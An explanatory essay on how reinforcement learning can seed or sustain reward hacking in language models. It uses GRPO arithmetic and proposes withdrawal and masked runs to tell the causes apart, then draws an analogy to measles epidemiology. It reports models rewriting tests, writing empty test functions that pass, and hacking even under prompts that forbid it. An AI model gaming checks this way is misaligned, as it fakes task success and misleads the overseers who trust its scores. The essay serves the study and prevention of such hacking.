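# Telling seeded misbehavior apart from self-sustaining misbehavior in reinforcement learning

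## Reinforcement learning, demonstrations and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model tries a task many times, a checking program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Developers apply it late in training, once the model can already write fluent text and code, and most open reasoning models now depend on it. A well-known problem is that if the checking program has a flaw, the model can learn to score well without doing the task. For example, a coding model may rewrite the tests that check its program.

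A model can learn to misbehave from examples that somebody put into its training data, or because its own attempts at misbehavior keep earning reward. Both can happen in the same run, and engineers who measure only how often the model misbehaves can't tell which one sustains the misbehavior. There is no established method for telling them apart.

### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a prompt with a full response that a person or another model wrote, so the behavior it shows comes from outside the model being trained. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on a set of demonstrations. At each position in the response, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the update raises the probability of the token in the demonstration. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the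 late stages of training, that SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, the long first stage on general text. The main difference is that developers mask the prompt, so the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no scoring step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes SFT and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which the update from each piece of text is multiplied by a weight. In SFT the weight is 1 for every demonstration, so a demonstration of cheating counts as much as a demonstration of honest work. If 4 in 100 demonstrations show cheating, a model that fits them well will cheat in about 4 in 100 of its responses. A model that cheats more often than that will cheat less after more SFT on the same demonstrations.

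Developers usually apply SFT before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on thousands of "cold-start" examples before the first reinforcement learning stage. One reason for this order is that reinforcement learning can make a behavior more frequent only if the model already produces it occasionally.

### Learning from the model's own rollouts

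In reinforcement learning the text comes from the model itself. One complete response, or one complete sequence of actions if the model is working as an agent, is a rollout. Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current version of the model ("policy" is the field's word for a model seen as a rule for choosing what to do next). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one turn of the loop into four steps:

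1. The model samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt.
2. A verifier scores each one. The verifier may be a program that compares answers or runs tests, or it may be another language model. In the simplest case it gives 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected".
3. The algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

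In reinforcement learning, each update slightly changes the model, which then samples the next batch. A behavior that earned reward in one batch is a little more common in the next, where it can earn reward again. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lacks this feedback because its demonstrations stay the same whatever the model does.

In practice, rollouts usually come from a slightly older copy of the model, because Lambert notes that keeping training exactly on-policy would slow it down too much. In DeepSeek's run, the engineers split the 8,192 rollouts from each sampling phase into 16 portions and updated the model once on each. By the last portion, the model was fifteen updates ahead of the copy that generated the rollouts. Algorithms correct for this by comparing each token's probability under the new and old copies and limiting how much the difference can affect the update. The lag is small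 enough that people still call such training on-policy.

The most common algorithm for the comparison step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its predecessor needed a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO does without that model and uses the group's own average. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

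$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around that average. Every token in the rollout then gets this one number as its weight.

Suppose a group has eight rollouts for one coding prompt. Two rewrite the tests so that any program passes, one writes a correct program, and five write programs that fail. Three rewards are 1 and five are 0, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484.

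| Rollouts | What they do | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rewrite the tests | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | Writes a correct program | 1 | +1.29 |
| 5 | Write programs that fail | 0 | −0.77 |

The two hacks and the honest solution get the same advantage because the formula uses only reward. Two of the three accepted rollouts rewrote tests, so two thirds of the upward weight in this group goes to rewriting tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026) state more generally in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

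How strongly training amplifies a hack depends on the rest of the group. A hack among seven failures gets an advantage of +2.65, but the same hack among seven correct programs gets zero, because all eight rewards are 1. A group in which all eight attempts fail also provides no training signal, which is a nuisance for developers. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a small model failed all eight tries on nearly half of a batch of 256 problems.

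### Demonstrations inside the loop

Because of those empty groups, developers also supply demonstrations during reinforcement learning. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One alternates reinforcement learning with steps of SFT. The other adds outside responses to the model's own rollouts, and the algorithm treats them as members of the group. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, with one demonstration and seven on-policy rollouts per prompt. *MAG* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, combines up to two stored expert runs with six on-policy ones. It schedules the tasks that have expert runs first, so later rounds of training continue without demonstrations.

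All of these projects wanted to teach good behavior. The arithmetic is the same if the demonstration is a hack that the verifier accepts. Put it in a group with seven failures, and the demonstration gets +2.65 while each failure gets −0.38, where without it the group would have taught nothing. Now suppose one of the seven on-policy rollouts is a hack too. With no demonstration present, that rollout's advantage would be +2.45. With the demonstration it is +1.73, because the extra accepted response has raised the average. So the demonstration teaches the hack and at the same time shrinks the reward signal on the model's own hacks. (Yan and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation in their experiments. That changes the sizes but not the direction.)

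### The KL penalty and the reference model

Many versions of the loop penalize the model under training for drifting away from a fixed earlier copy, called the reference model. The penalty grows with the drift, which is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is roughly how much more probable the model's typical responses have become than they were under the reference model, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes the reference model from the slightly older copy that samples the rollouts. The two are easy to confuse, but the penalty measures drift only from the reference model.

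The weight on the penalty for drifting from the reference model varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. DeepSeek's later R1 run used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. Yan and colleagues set the weight to zero and say that omitting the penalty has become increasingly common.

The KL penalty can slow a hack that the reference model almost never produces. But the reference model is usually the model as it stood after SFT. If the demonstrations contained the hack, the reference model hacks too, and the penalty then discourages the policy from hacking less than the reference model as well as from hacking more. If the developer refreshes the reference model every few hundred steps, it also picks up whatever the policy has learned during the run.

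### Proxy reward and true reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They separate the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which is used in training. The two are "hackable" if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms of equal value but is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms gives a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

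*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently, as a policy trained on the proxy reward doing worse on the true reward than the base policy it is compared with. Both definitions apply to whole policies, but counting how often a model hacks requires a definition for a single rollout. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides one, along with a small arithmetic testbed in which a model can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test. A rollout is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, meaning that the model received the training reward without doing the intended task.

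The hack rate is the share of on-policy rollouts that are hacks, and the pass rate is the share that the verifier accepts. In the group of eight above, the hack rate is 25% and the pass rate is 37.5%. Whether a run counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. A run can improve at its task overall and still hack in one rollout out of 25. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, that run would show no reward hacking, but its hack rate is 4%.

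The single-rollout definition also applies regardless of how the error came about. A wrong program that passes incomplete tests is a hack, and so is a program that rewrites the tests. The update treats the two alike, and verifiers offer many opportunities for both. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack that found known-incorrect patches able to pass on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair problems. They also cite language-model judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon.

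Counting hacks requires information that the training loop doesn't have. In the Countdown-Code testbed, the true reward is easy to compute because it's arithmetic, and Khalifa and colleagues used it only for measurement, not for training. Most tasks have no true reward that is so easy to compute. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the complete record of a run (prompts, rollouts, verdicts, gradients) looks statistically the same whether or not some of the accepted rollouts are wrong, so no monitor can find hacks from the verifier's feedback alone. The proof assumes no outside knowledge of correctness, which a person does have when they read a rollout and see it overwrite the test file. Anyone who reports a hack rate of 4% must therefore have checked a sample of rollouts by some means other than the verifier.

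### A steady hack rate of 4%

Suppose a team checks a coding run this way and finds that about 4% of on-policy rollouts rewrite the tests at every checkpoint. The team also discovers that the training batches have included demonstrations of the same hack all along. It removes the demonstrations and continues training. Does the hack rate fall, stay the same, or rise?

The rate of hacking would fall after the demonstrations were removed if they had been sustaining it. In that case, the demonstrations in each batch had been reteaching the hack, while the model's own hacks received too little advantage to offset whatever was making them less likely, such as a KL penalty toward a clean reference model or honest solutions whose probability rose faster.

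The hack rate could also stay at 4%. If the hacks occur mostly on prompts where every rollout passes, their advantage there is zero, so no update directly affects them. In that case, the model learned the hack from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning did not remove it.

The hack rate can rise when the demonstrations are removed. Suppose they arrive as SFT steps between the turns of the loop, and about 4% of them hack while the rest are honest. SFT pulls the model toward that mix, which can lower the hack rate as well as raise it. Removing the whole set leaves less to counteract the reward on the model's own hacks, so the hack rate can go up. If it does, the hack is self-sustaining, meaning roughly that reward on the model's own rollouts is enough to keep it going. If the team removes only the hacking demonstrations and keeps the honest ones, SFT pulls the hack rate down instead.

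A hacking rate that stays flat at 4% is consistent with all of these explanations, but they call for different repairs. If the rate would fall once the hacking demonstrations were removed, the team should clean its data. Gupta and Joshi report that selecting demonstrations by true reward instead of proxy reward removes hacking that a model would otherwise learn from them. If the rate would rise anyway, cleaning the data is not enough, because the model now generates its own examples of the hack and the verifier rewards them. The team then has to repair the reward, which tends to be slow, piecemeal work. In one study in the survey, fixing the 18 worst test suites eliminated only about half of the wrong code that the tests were likely to accept. If the rate would stay the same, the team has to train out the hacking the model has already learned, as well as clean the data.

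Repairing the reward first doesn't always help. If the demonstrations are in GRPO groups and the verifier scores them, a better verifier gives the hacking ones a reward of 0, and they start to train the model against the hack. But the verifier never scores demonstrations used for SFT, so those that hack keep teaching it with a weight of 1.

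## What counts as seeded and what counts as self-sustaining

To say that demonstrations sustain a hack is to say that the hack rate would drop without them, which is a claim about a different training run from the one at hand. So both conditions need definitions that compare runs. The literature has no agreed definitions, and the ones below are proposals. They use four runs with the same base model, prompts, verifier and settings:

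1. The seeded run receives injection of the hack throughout.
2. The unseeded run never receives any.
3. The withdrawal run is a copy of the seeded run that continues from some checkpoint with the injection stopped.
4. The masked run is a copy of the withdrawal run in which the engineers also delete hacking rollouts from each group before they compute advantages, so reward can't reinforce the hack.

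A hack depends on injection if it is more common in the seeded run than in the unseeded run and its rate returns to the unseeded level in the withdrawal run. A hack is self-sustaining if its rate holds steady or rises in the withdrawal run and is lower in the masked run. The definition includes the masked run because a rate can hold steady for reasons unrelated to reward.

Mixed cases are likely. Suppose the unseeded run never hacks, and stopping injection in the seeded run lowers the hacking rate from 4% to 2%, where it settles. Then continued injection accounted for half of the hacking, and the other half may be self-sustaining.

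Deciding how long to wait after withdrawal is difficult. Rad and colleagues model training as a competition between types of response and find that wrong answers can fade very slowly even when the verifier is better than chance. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the share of wrong ones eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Halving that share then takes about as many further updates as training has already had. An engineer who watches for only fifty updates late in a long run could mistake this slow decline for persistence.

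### Neutral persistence, spontaneous emergence and transfer

Neutral persistence means a behavior stays because no update pushes it up or down. In Rad and colleagues' model, this happens when the verifier accepts wrong answers exactly as often as right ones. The expected update is then zero at any hack rate, so a rate of 4% stays near 4% and a rate of 40% stays near 40%, apart from random drift. This suggests another check besides masking, which is to fine-tune the model on honest examples until the hack rate is 1% and then resume reinforcement learning. A neutral hack stays near 1%, while a hack that reward was holding at 4% climbs back.

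Equal reward for hacks and honest solutions doesn't by itself make a hack neutral. As long as some rollouts on the prompt fail, both kinds of accepted response become more common relative to the failures, and Rad and colleagues show that the more common kind grows faster. A rare hack would therefore become rarer relative to a common honest solution. A hack is more likely to be truly neutral on prompts where every rollout passes.

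A hack emerges spontaneously if it appears in the unseeded run. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. The grader had a known flaw that made it accept any solution that came with its own test function, as long as that function ran without an error. A function that tested nothing therefore earned full reward. The team supplied no demonstrations of this hack. The rate of responses that gave a wrong solution with its own passing test function rose from 0.0% before training to 49.8% after (standard deviation 7.8 points).

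This bears on a disagreement that *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes. On one view, reinforcement learning is robust to verifier errors, and any hacking comes from the base model. On the other, reinforcement learning amplifies hacking that a trace of contamination seeded. A rise from 0.0% to about 50% without demonstrations is hard to square with the idea that training adds nothing. But the base model may still have supplied the first examples. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a type of response with zero probability can never appear, so something must start it off. The measured 0.0% probably means "too rare to show up in the evaluation". (A real network is less strict than the model, since training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones.)

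Spontaneous emergence also complicates the definition of dependence. If the team had injected the same hack early and then stopped, the seeded and unseeded runs might have ended at matching rates near 50%, even though reward was sustaining the hack in both. The demonstrations may only have made the hack appear sooner, so the masked run is needed to determine what sustains it now. The unseeded run must also have the same settings as the seeded one. When Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, the hack never appeared, though the model also gained little accuracy from training.

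Transfer occurs when rewarding a behavior on one task makes that behavior more common on another. Zhao and colleagues trained a model under a single system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message), then tested it under others. It still hacked in 53.6% of responses under a prompt that explicitly prohibited hacking. Training never used that prompt, so no rollout under it had earned a reward. Only masking hacks under the training prompt could therefore lower this rate.

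Transfer can also reduce hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* found that sharing one model across prompts suppresses hacks that work on few prompts and amplifies hacks that work on many. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

The runs separate the cases like this:

| Case | Unseeded run | Withdrawal run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on injection | Low | Falls to the unseeded rate | Also falls |
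| Seeded, now self-sustaining | Low, or slower to rise | Holds or rises | Lower than in the withdrawal run |
| Neutral persistence | Low | Holds | Holds |
| Spontaneous and self-sustaining | Rises as well | Holds or rises | Lower than in the withdrawal run |
| Transfer from another task | Rises if the other task rewards the behavior | Holds while the other task stays in training | Lower only if masking covers the other task |

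### Seeded in origin, self-sustaining now

Where a hack came from and what keeps it going are separate questions. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, the hacks came from demonstrations but became more common without further ones. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture that included hacks, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, or 320 responses in all, with no more demonstrations. The verifier accepted 69.5% of test responses at the start and 99.4% at the end, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Assuming the verifier accepted every correct response, the hack rate rose from 39% to about 97%. The results changed in the same direction in all five repetitions and in runs from a second fine-tuning mixture.

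This model learned its hacks from demonstrations, which ended before the first round of GRPO. Hacking increased afterwards, which is the pattern of a self-sustaining hack. Injection can't explain the increase because it had already stopped, and neutral persistence doesn't predict one. However, both mixtures involved fine-tuning, so comparing them doesn't show whether the model would have learned the hack from GRPO alone.

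### Routes of injection

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is the simplest way to seed misbehavior. It sets the starting point but adds nothing to later updates, unless the fine-tuned model is also the reference model. Other methods can keep injecting misbehavior during training, and an engineer who wants to stop the injection has to turn off all of them.

**An expert trace in the group.** Zhang and colleagues compare putting an expert response among a prompt's G rollouts, term by term, with the more familiar method of running GRPO on the other rollouts and adding an imitation loss. The expert trace also works as an imitation loss, but with a variable weight. On the first update after sampling, its contribution to the gradient (leaving out the KL penalty) is

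$$\frac{A_S}{G\,|S|}\sum_{t=1}^{|S|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(S_t)$$

where S is the expert trace, |S| is its length in tokens, A_S is its advantage, and π_θ(S_t) is the probability that the model gives to token t of the trace. The sum is what ordinary fine-tuning on the trace would use.

An injected hack in a GRPO group loses influence as the model's pass rate rises, whether the model passes honestly or by hacking, because the trace's advantage shrinks. If the verifier accepts k of the G responses, counting the trace, then A_S is √((G − k)/k). In a group of eight, A_S is 2.65 when only the trace passes, 1 when four responses pass, and 0 when all eight pass. An added imitation loss keeps the same weight throughout.

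Some methods stop injection entirely once the model can pass. *SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) imitates demonstrations only on prompts where every rollout scores zero. On hard tasks, imitation was frequent early in training and became less so as the model improved. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents that operate a computer. It replaces one failed rollout with a stored successful run only when all eight rollouts have failed. If the stored run were a hack, the model's first successful copy of it would end the injection for that group. After that, the model's behavior on that prompt would depend mostly on reward. This is close to a withdrawal test, but it is biased because injection stops first on the prompts where the model has already started to pass.

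**Hints in the prompt.** Zhang and colleagues also developed a method that adds the opening part of an expert solution to the question and lets the model finish. The algorithm searches for a hint length at which some rollouts pass and others fail, then trains the model on its own continuation, not on the hint. Even so, training with 40% of each expert solution as a hint improved accuracy on questions without hints. Training with hints that point toward a hack could presumably lead the model to use the hack on questions without hints too.

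Whether the model wrote something is a poor test of whether the behavior came from outside, because the model may have been following hints. Wang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, turn 115 successful expert runs into step-by-step plans. Their agent succeeded 88 times when following the plans, and the team stored those runs and later added them to training groups without the plans. The agent produced every action in the stored runs, but it would rarely have found many of them alone.

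**A contaminated reference model.** A KL penalty toward a model that hacks is a continuing source of the hack. The standard result, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, concerns the policy that best balances reward against the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀(y) is the reference model's probability of response y, R(y) is the reward and β is the weight on the penalty. Suppose that on some prompt the reference model solves the problem honestly in 40% of responses and hacks in 4%. If the verifier accepts both, they have the same exponential factor, which cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. Training may eliminate the failures, but at the optimum the hack is still one tenth as common as the honest solution.

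If the verifier starts rejecting the hack, the same formula multiplies the hack's odds relative to the honest solution by e^(−1/β), which is about one in 70 billion when β is 0.04. A contaminated reference model can therefore preserve a hack that still earns reward, but it does almost nothing to preserve one that doesn't.

GRPO doesn't optimize exactly this objective, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) works out the corresponding result. It finds that, under mild assumptions, GRPO's pass rate, which includes accepted hacks, converges to a level above the reference model's.

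Refreshing the reference model during the run may not remove seeded misbehavior. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that training in k stages, with a fresh reference model for each, has the same optimum as one stage with a penalty k times weaker. A weaker penalty still leaves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses unchanged. But in the paper's experiments, refreshing the reference model gave a significantly higher true reward than a single stage, which the argument did not predict. This is a reason not to rely too much on the optimum.

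A developer can store successful rollouts and train on them again later, which is called replay. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares replay with a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the model toward its behavior before training, while replay brings back accepted solutions that the model found during training. If one of those solutions was a hack, replay could keep training the model on it after new rollouts had stopped producing it. Wang and colleagues' method makes seeded and self-sustaining misbehavior even harder to tell apart, because their store replaces an expert-guided run with one of the agent's own successes whenever the agent solves the task.

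In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model passes a hidden trait to the model under training without supplying any text to imitate. The paper scored every response with two judges and split the scores into an average and a difference. Training on the average alone removed the transfer, although the difference made up only a few percent of the reward's variance. The trait comes from outside the model but reaches it only through reward on its own rollouts, so it makes more sense to count the judge as part of the reward than as injection. Replacing the judge would probably help in such a run, but removing demonstrations would not.

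### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that went through several of these routes. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and staff traced much of it to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose.

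The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The company then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

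The extra reward in this comparison may have been for playfulness rather than the word "goblin", if playful answers also mentioned goblins more often. That makes little difference to what sustained the habit, because the update raises the probability of everything in a high-scoring rollout. The goblins look self-sustaining under the Nerdy prompt, though OpenAI reports no run that removed that reward and left everything else unchanged.

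Transfer is the most likely explanation for goblins appearing without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only under that prompt, yet over training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Zhao and colleagues later reproduced this kind of spread on a small scale. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers containing "Goblin" under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the word then appeared in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% of responses under others.

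Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. The company had stopped offering a prompt to users, which doesn't by itself change the model, so this wasn't a withdrawal test. If former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions at the ordinary rate, total mentions would fall by about two thirds without any retraining.

GPT-5.5 is more informative but harder to interpret. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, both overall and in responses without that personality. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI describes a loop in which reward makes mentions of these creatures more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts become fine-tuning data, and the next round of training starts from a model more likely to produce such mentions.

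If the system is the single training run that produced GPT-5.5, the goblins in its fine-tuning data count as seeding because they came from outside the run. An unseeded GPT-5.5 would have trained on data without them. It is uncertain whether reward then made the habit self-sustaining. Training began before the company found the cause, so the reward that favored goblins may still have been in use, but the company doesn't say whether it was in its account.

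If we count the whole succession of models as the system, the same data are its own old rollouts, and nobody outside had to supply the goblins. The habit could then sustain itself across generations even if each individual run depended on its seeding.

Reusing one model's outputs to train the next wouldn't by itself explain why a behavior grows. Fine-tuning mostly copies the frequency of a behavior in its data, so a random sample of ordinary outputs would keep goblins about equally common from model to model, which is neutral persistence. For GPT-5.5 to mention goblins more often, something had to favor them. This could have been the reward, or a larger share of Nerdy-style rollouts in the fine-tuning data than in ordinary traffic.

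Earlier training of this kind may also make the habit spread more easily. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under particular personas. Goblin mentions were 63.5 percentage points more common under the training persona than under other prompts. When the models had first learned the same habit with no system prompt, the gap was only 4.8 points. If goblins entered GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data under ordinary prompts, later rewarding goblin mentions under one personality could have spread the habit more widely than it did in earlier models. Nobody has tested this on OpenAI's models.

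OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it did both, if later models use those words less, we won't know which change was responsible. Filtering the fine-tuning data removes the seeding for a team in charge of one run, but when a company trains each model partly on the last one's output, filtering only interrupts the loop, and a reward that still favored goblins could start it again.

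## How epidemiologists separate imported cases from local spread

Health officials in a country that has nearly eliminated measles face much the same problem as the team with the steady 4% hack rate. A few cases turn up every month, either because travelers keep bringing in the virus and starting small outbreaks that die out, or because the virus is spreading well enough inside the country to persist without being reintroduced. The monthly count can look the same either way, but quarantining travelers will end the outbreaks only if travelers are sustaining them.

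In *Epidemiology of transmissible diseases after elimination*, De Serres, Gay and Farrington (2000) defined a disease as eliminated from a country once sustained transmission can't occur and outbreaks started by imported cases end without intervention. This definition allows some cases, since having none at all would require everyone to be immune. Officials can check whether a country meets it by monitoring the share of cases that are imported and the size of outbreaks. Measles researchers still use this approach.

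*How absolute is zero?* (2010), an article on malaria, defines endemic transmission as the local infection that would persist even if all importation stopped. The withdrawal run makes the same comparison. But a health ministry usually can't stop all importation, so epidemiologists have to use the cases they have to estimate how much infection would persist.

### Chains of cases

An imported case is a person who caught the infection outside the population under study, either abroad or from an animal. A local case is a person who caught it from someone inside that population. If a traveler comes home with measles and infects a neighbor, the traveler is an imported case and the neighbor is a local one.

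The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2026) gives an R between 12 and 18 for measles in a population with no immunity. Vaccination leaves the virus far fewer people to infect, so in most countries R is much lower. Epidemiologists call this lower number the effective reproduction number.

The standard model of a chain of infections is a branching process. One imported case infects R people on average, each of them infects R more, and so on. The second generation therefore has R² cases on average and the third has R³. If R is below one, the average size of the whole chain, including the imported case, is

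$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

At R = 0.5 the average chain has two cases, at 0.9 it has ten, and at 0.99 it has a hundred. Above R = 1, the average has no finite value. A chain can still die out early, because the first person may infect nobody, but some chains keep growing until people change their behavior or too few are left to infect. *Factors Associated With Measles Transmission in the United States* (2019) calls the outbreaks that become possible above this threshold "self-sustaining".

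A steady supply of imported cases can keep case numbers level even when R is below one and local spread cannot sustain itself. Suppose ten imported cases arrive every month and R is 0.8. Each one starts a chain of five cases on average, including itself, so the country settles at about 50 cases a month, of which 40 are local. Routledge, Romero Chevéz and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating spatiotemporally varying malaria reproduction numbers in a near elimination setting*, point out that imports can therefore make control measures look less effective than they are.

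R is an average, and individual cases vary a lot around it. *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* (Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues, 2013) describes this variation with a negative binomial distribution, whose second parameter, k, is small when a few people cause most of the infections. At R = 0.7, the average chain has 3.3 cases whatever k is. But the share of imported cases that infect nobody rises from about 50% when infections are purely random (a Poisson distribution) to 65% at k = 0.5 and 76% at k = 0.16, a value like that of the 2003 SARS epidemic. When k is small, most outbreaks are single cases and a few are very large, so an estimate of R from a handful of outbreaks depends heavily on whether they include a large one.

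### The share of imported cases

Each chain starts with one imported case and has 1/(1−R) cases on average. If G is the share of detected cases that were imported, then

$$G = \frac{1}{1/(1-R)} = 1-R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = 1-G$$

Each local case caught the infection from exactly one earlier case, so the number of local cases equals the number of infections that all the cases caused. Dividing that number by the total number of cases gives R, the average number of infections each case caused. If 80 out of 100 cases are local, the 100 cases caused 80 infections, and R is 0.8.

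Doctors in El Salvador confirmed 91 malaria cases between 2010 and early 2016, 30 of them imported. The formula gives an R of 61/91, or 0.67. Routledge and colleagues also estimated who had probably infected whom, mostly from the dates when symptoms began, and got an average R of 0.61. The two figures are close partly because both methods start from the same 61 local cases.

The formula is convenient because epidemiologists don't need to know which cases belong to the same outbreak, what share of cases doctors detect, or the value of k. But it depends on several conditions.

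The estimate works only when R is below one. Because G is a share and can't be negative, 1−G never exceeds one, however fast the disease is spreading. If R is 1.5, local cases soon outnumber imports by so much that the estimate rises toward one and stays there. Cauchemez and colleagues give the 2009 influenza pandemic as an extreme case, since none of the detected human cases had a link to the pigs the virus came from.

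Doctors also have to detect imported and local cases at the same rate, though that rate can be very low. Suppose R is 0.7, so that 30 of every 100 cases are imports, and airport screening finds all 30 while clinics find only half of the 70 local cases. The records then contain 30 imports among 65 cases, and the formula gives 0.54 instead of 0.7.

Recording an imported case as local raises the estimate of R, and recording a local case as imported lowers it. The estimate also assumes that travelers infect as many people on average as anyone else does. Counting cases while an outbreak is still growing makes R look too low, because people who fell ill recently may not have infected anyone yet.

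### Measles in Iran

Epidemiologists have two other standard methods, one based on the sizes of outbreaks and one on how many generations they last. In *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran*, Piri, Karami and colleagues (2019) used all three on the same records of 759 cases in 153 outbreaks between 2014 and 2016, counting a single case with no onward spread as an outbreak. They classed a case as imported if the person was exposed to measles outside Iran 7 to 21 days before the rash. They found 157 imported cases, or 21% of the total, so the imported share gives an R of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.86).

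**Outbreak sizes.** Higher values of R produce larger outbreaks. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the probability that one import leads to an outbreak of exactly n cases is

$$P(n) = \frac{e^{-Rn}(Rn)^{n-1}}{n!}$$

About one import in eight leads to an outbreak of ten or more cases at R = 0.8, compared with fewer than one in 200 at R = 0.4. The estimated R is the value that makes the observed mix of outbreak sizes most probable. For Iran it was 0.83 (0.68 to 0.97).

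With complete records, this method's estimate is one minus the ratio of outbreaks to cases. For Iran that would be 1 − 153/759, or 0.80. This is close to the estimate from the imported share because each outbreak should contain one import, so the number of outbreaks should match the number of imports. In practice the two methods differ because researchers often leave out the smallest outbreaks, which surveillance can easily miss. Piri and colleagues left out outbreaks with fewer than three cases, so their estimate depends on the relative sizes of the larger ones.

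The average number of cases in the tenth generation after one import is R¹⁰. That is about 0.001 at R = 0.5 and 0.1 at R = 0.8, so long outbreaks are strong evidence of a high R. Piri and colleagues estimated the number of generations from the dates when the first and last people in an outbreak fell ill. A gap of up to six days meant everyone was in the same generation, 7 to 14 days meant one generation of spread, 15 to 24 days meant two, and each further ten days added one more. The longest outbreak lasted ten generations. This method gave an R of 0.76 (0.54 to 0.90). It needs only two dates per outbreak, so it still works if cases in the middle are missing.

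The yearly estimates agree much less well than the totals:

| Method | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share imported | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak sizes | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Generations | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

Iran had only 79 cases in 2016, and nine of them were known imports. The estimates for that year range from 0.30 to 0.89. The generation method gives 0.76 for the whole period, though none of its yearly estimates is above 0.55. This is strange because a pooled estimate would normally fall among the yearly ones, so the close agreement in the last column may be partly luck.

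Another difficulty is that investigators linked only 75 of the 153 outbreaks to an import. If the first case in each of the other 78 was an unrecognized import, the imported share would be 31% and R would be 0.69. Piri and colleagues warn that weak surveillance makes this method underestimate R, which is true when surveillance misses local cases more often than imports. But failing to recognize imports makes the method overestimate R.

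A value below one also doesn't prove much by itself here, because Piri and colleagues assume that every outbreak would end without human intervention, and an estimate from the imported share can't exceed one in any case. The size of the estimate is more informative. An R of 0.8 is some way below the threshold of one, but 0.97, the upper end of the interval from outbreak sizes, is almost at it.

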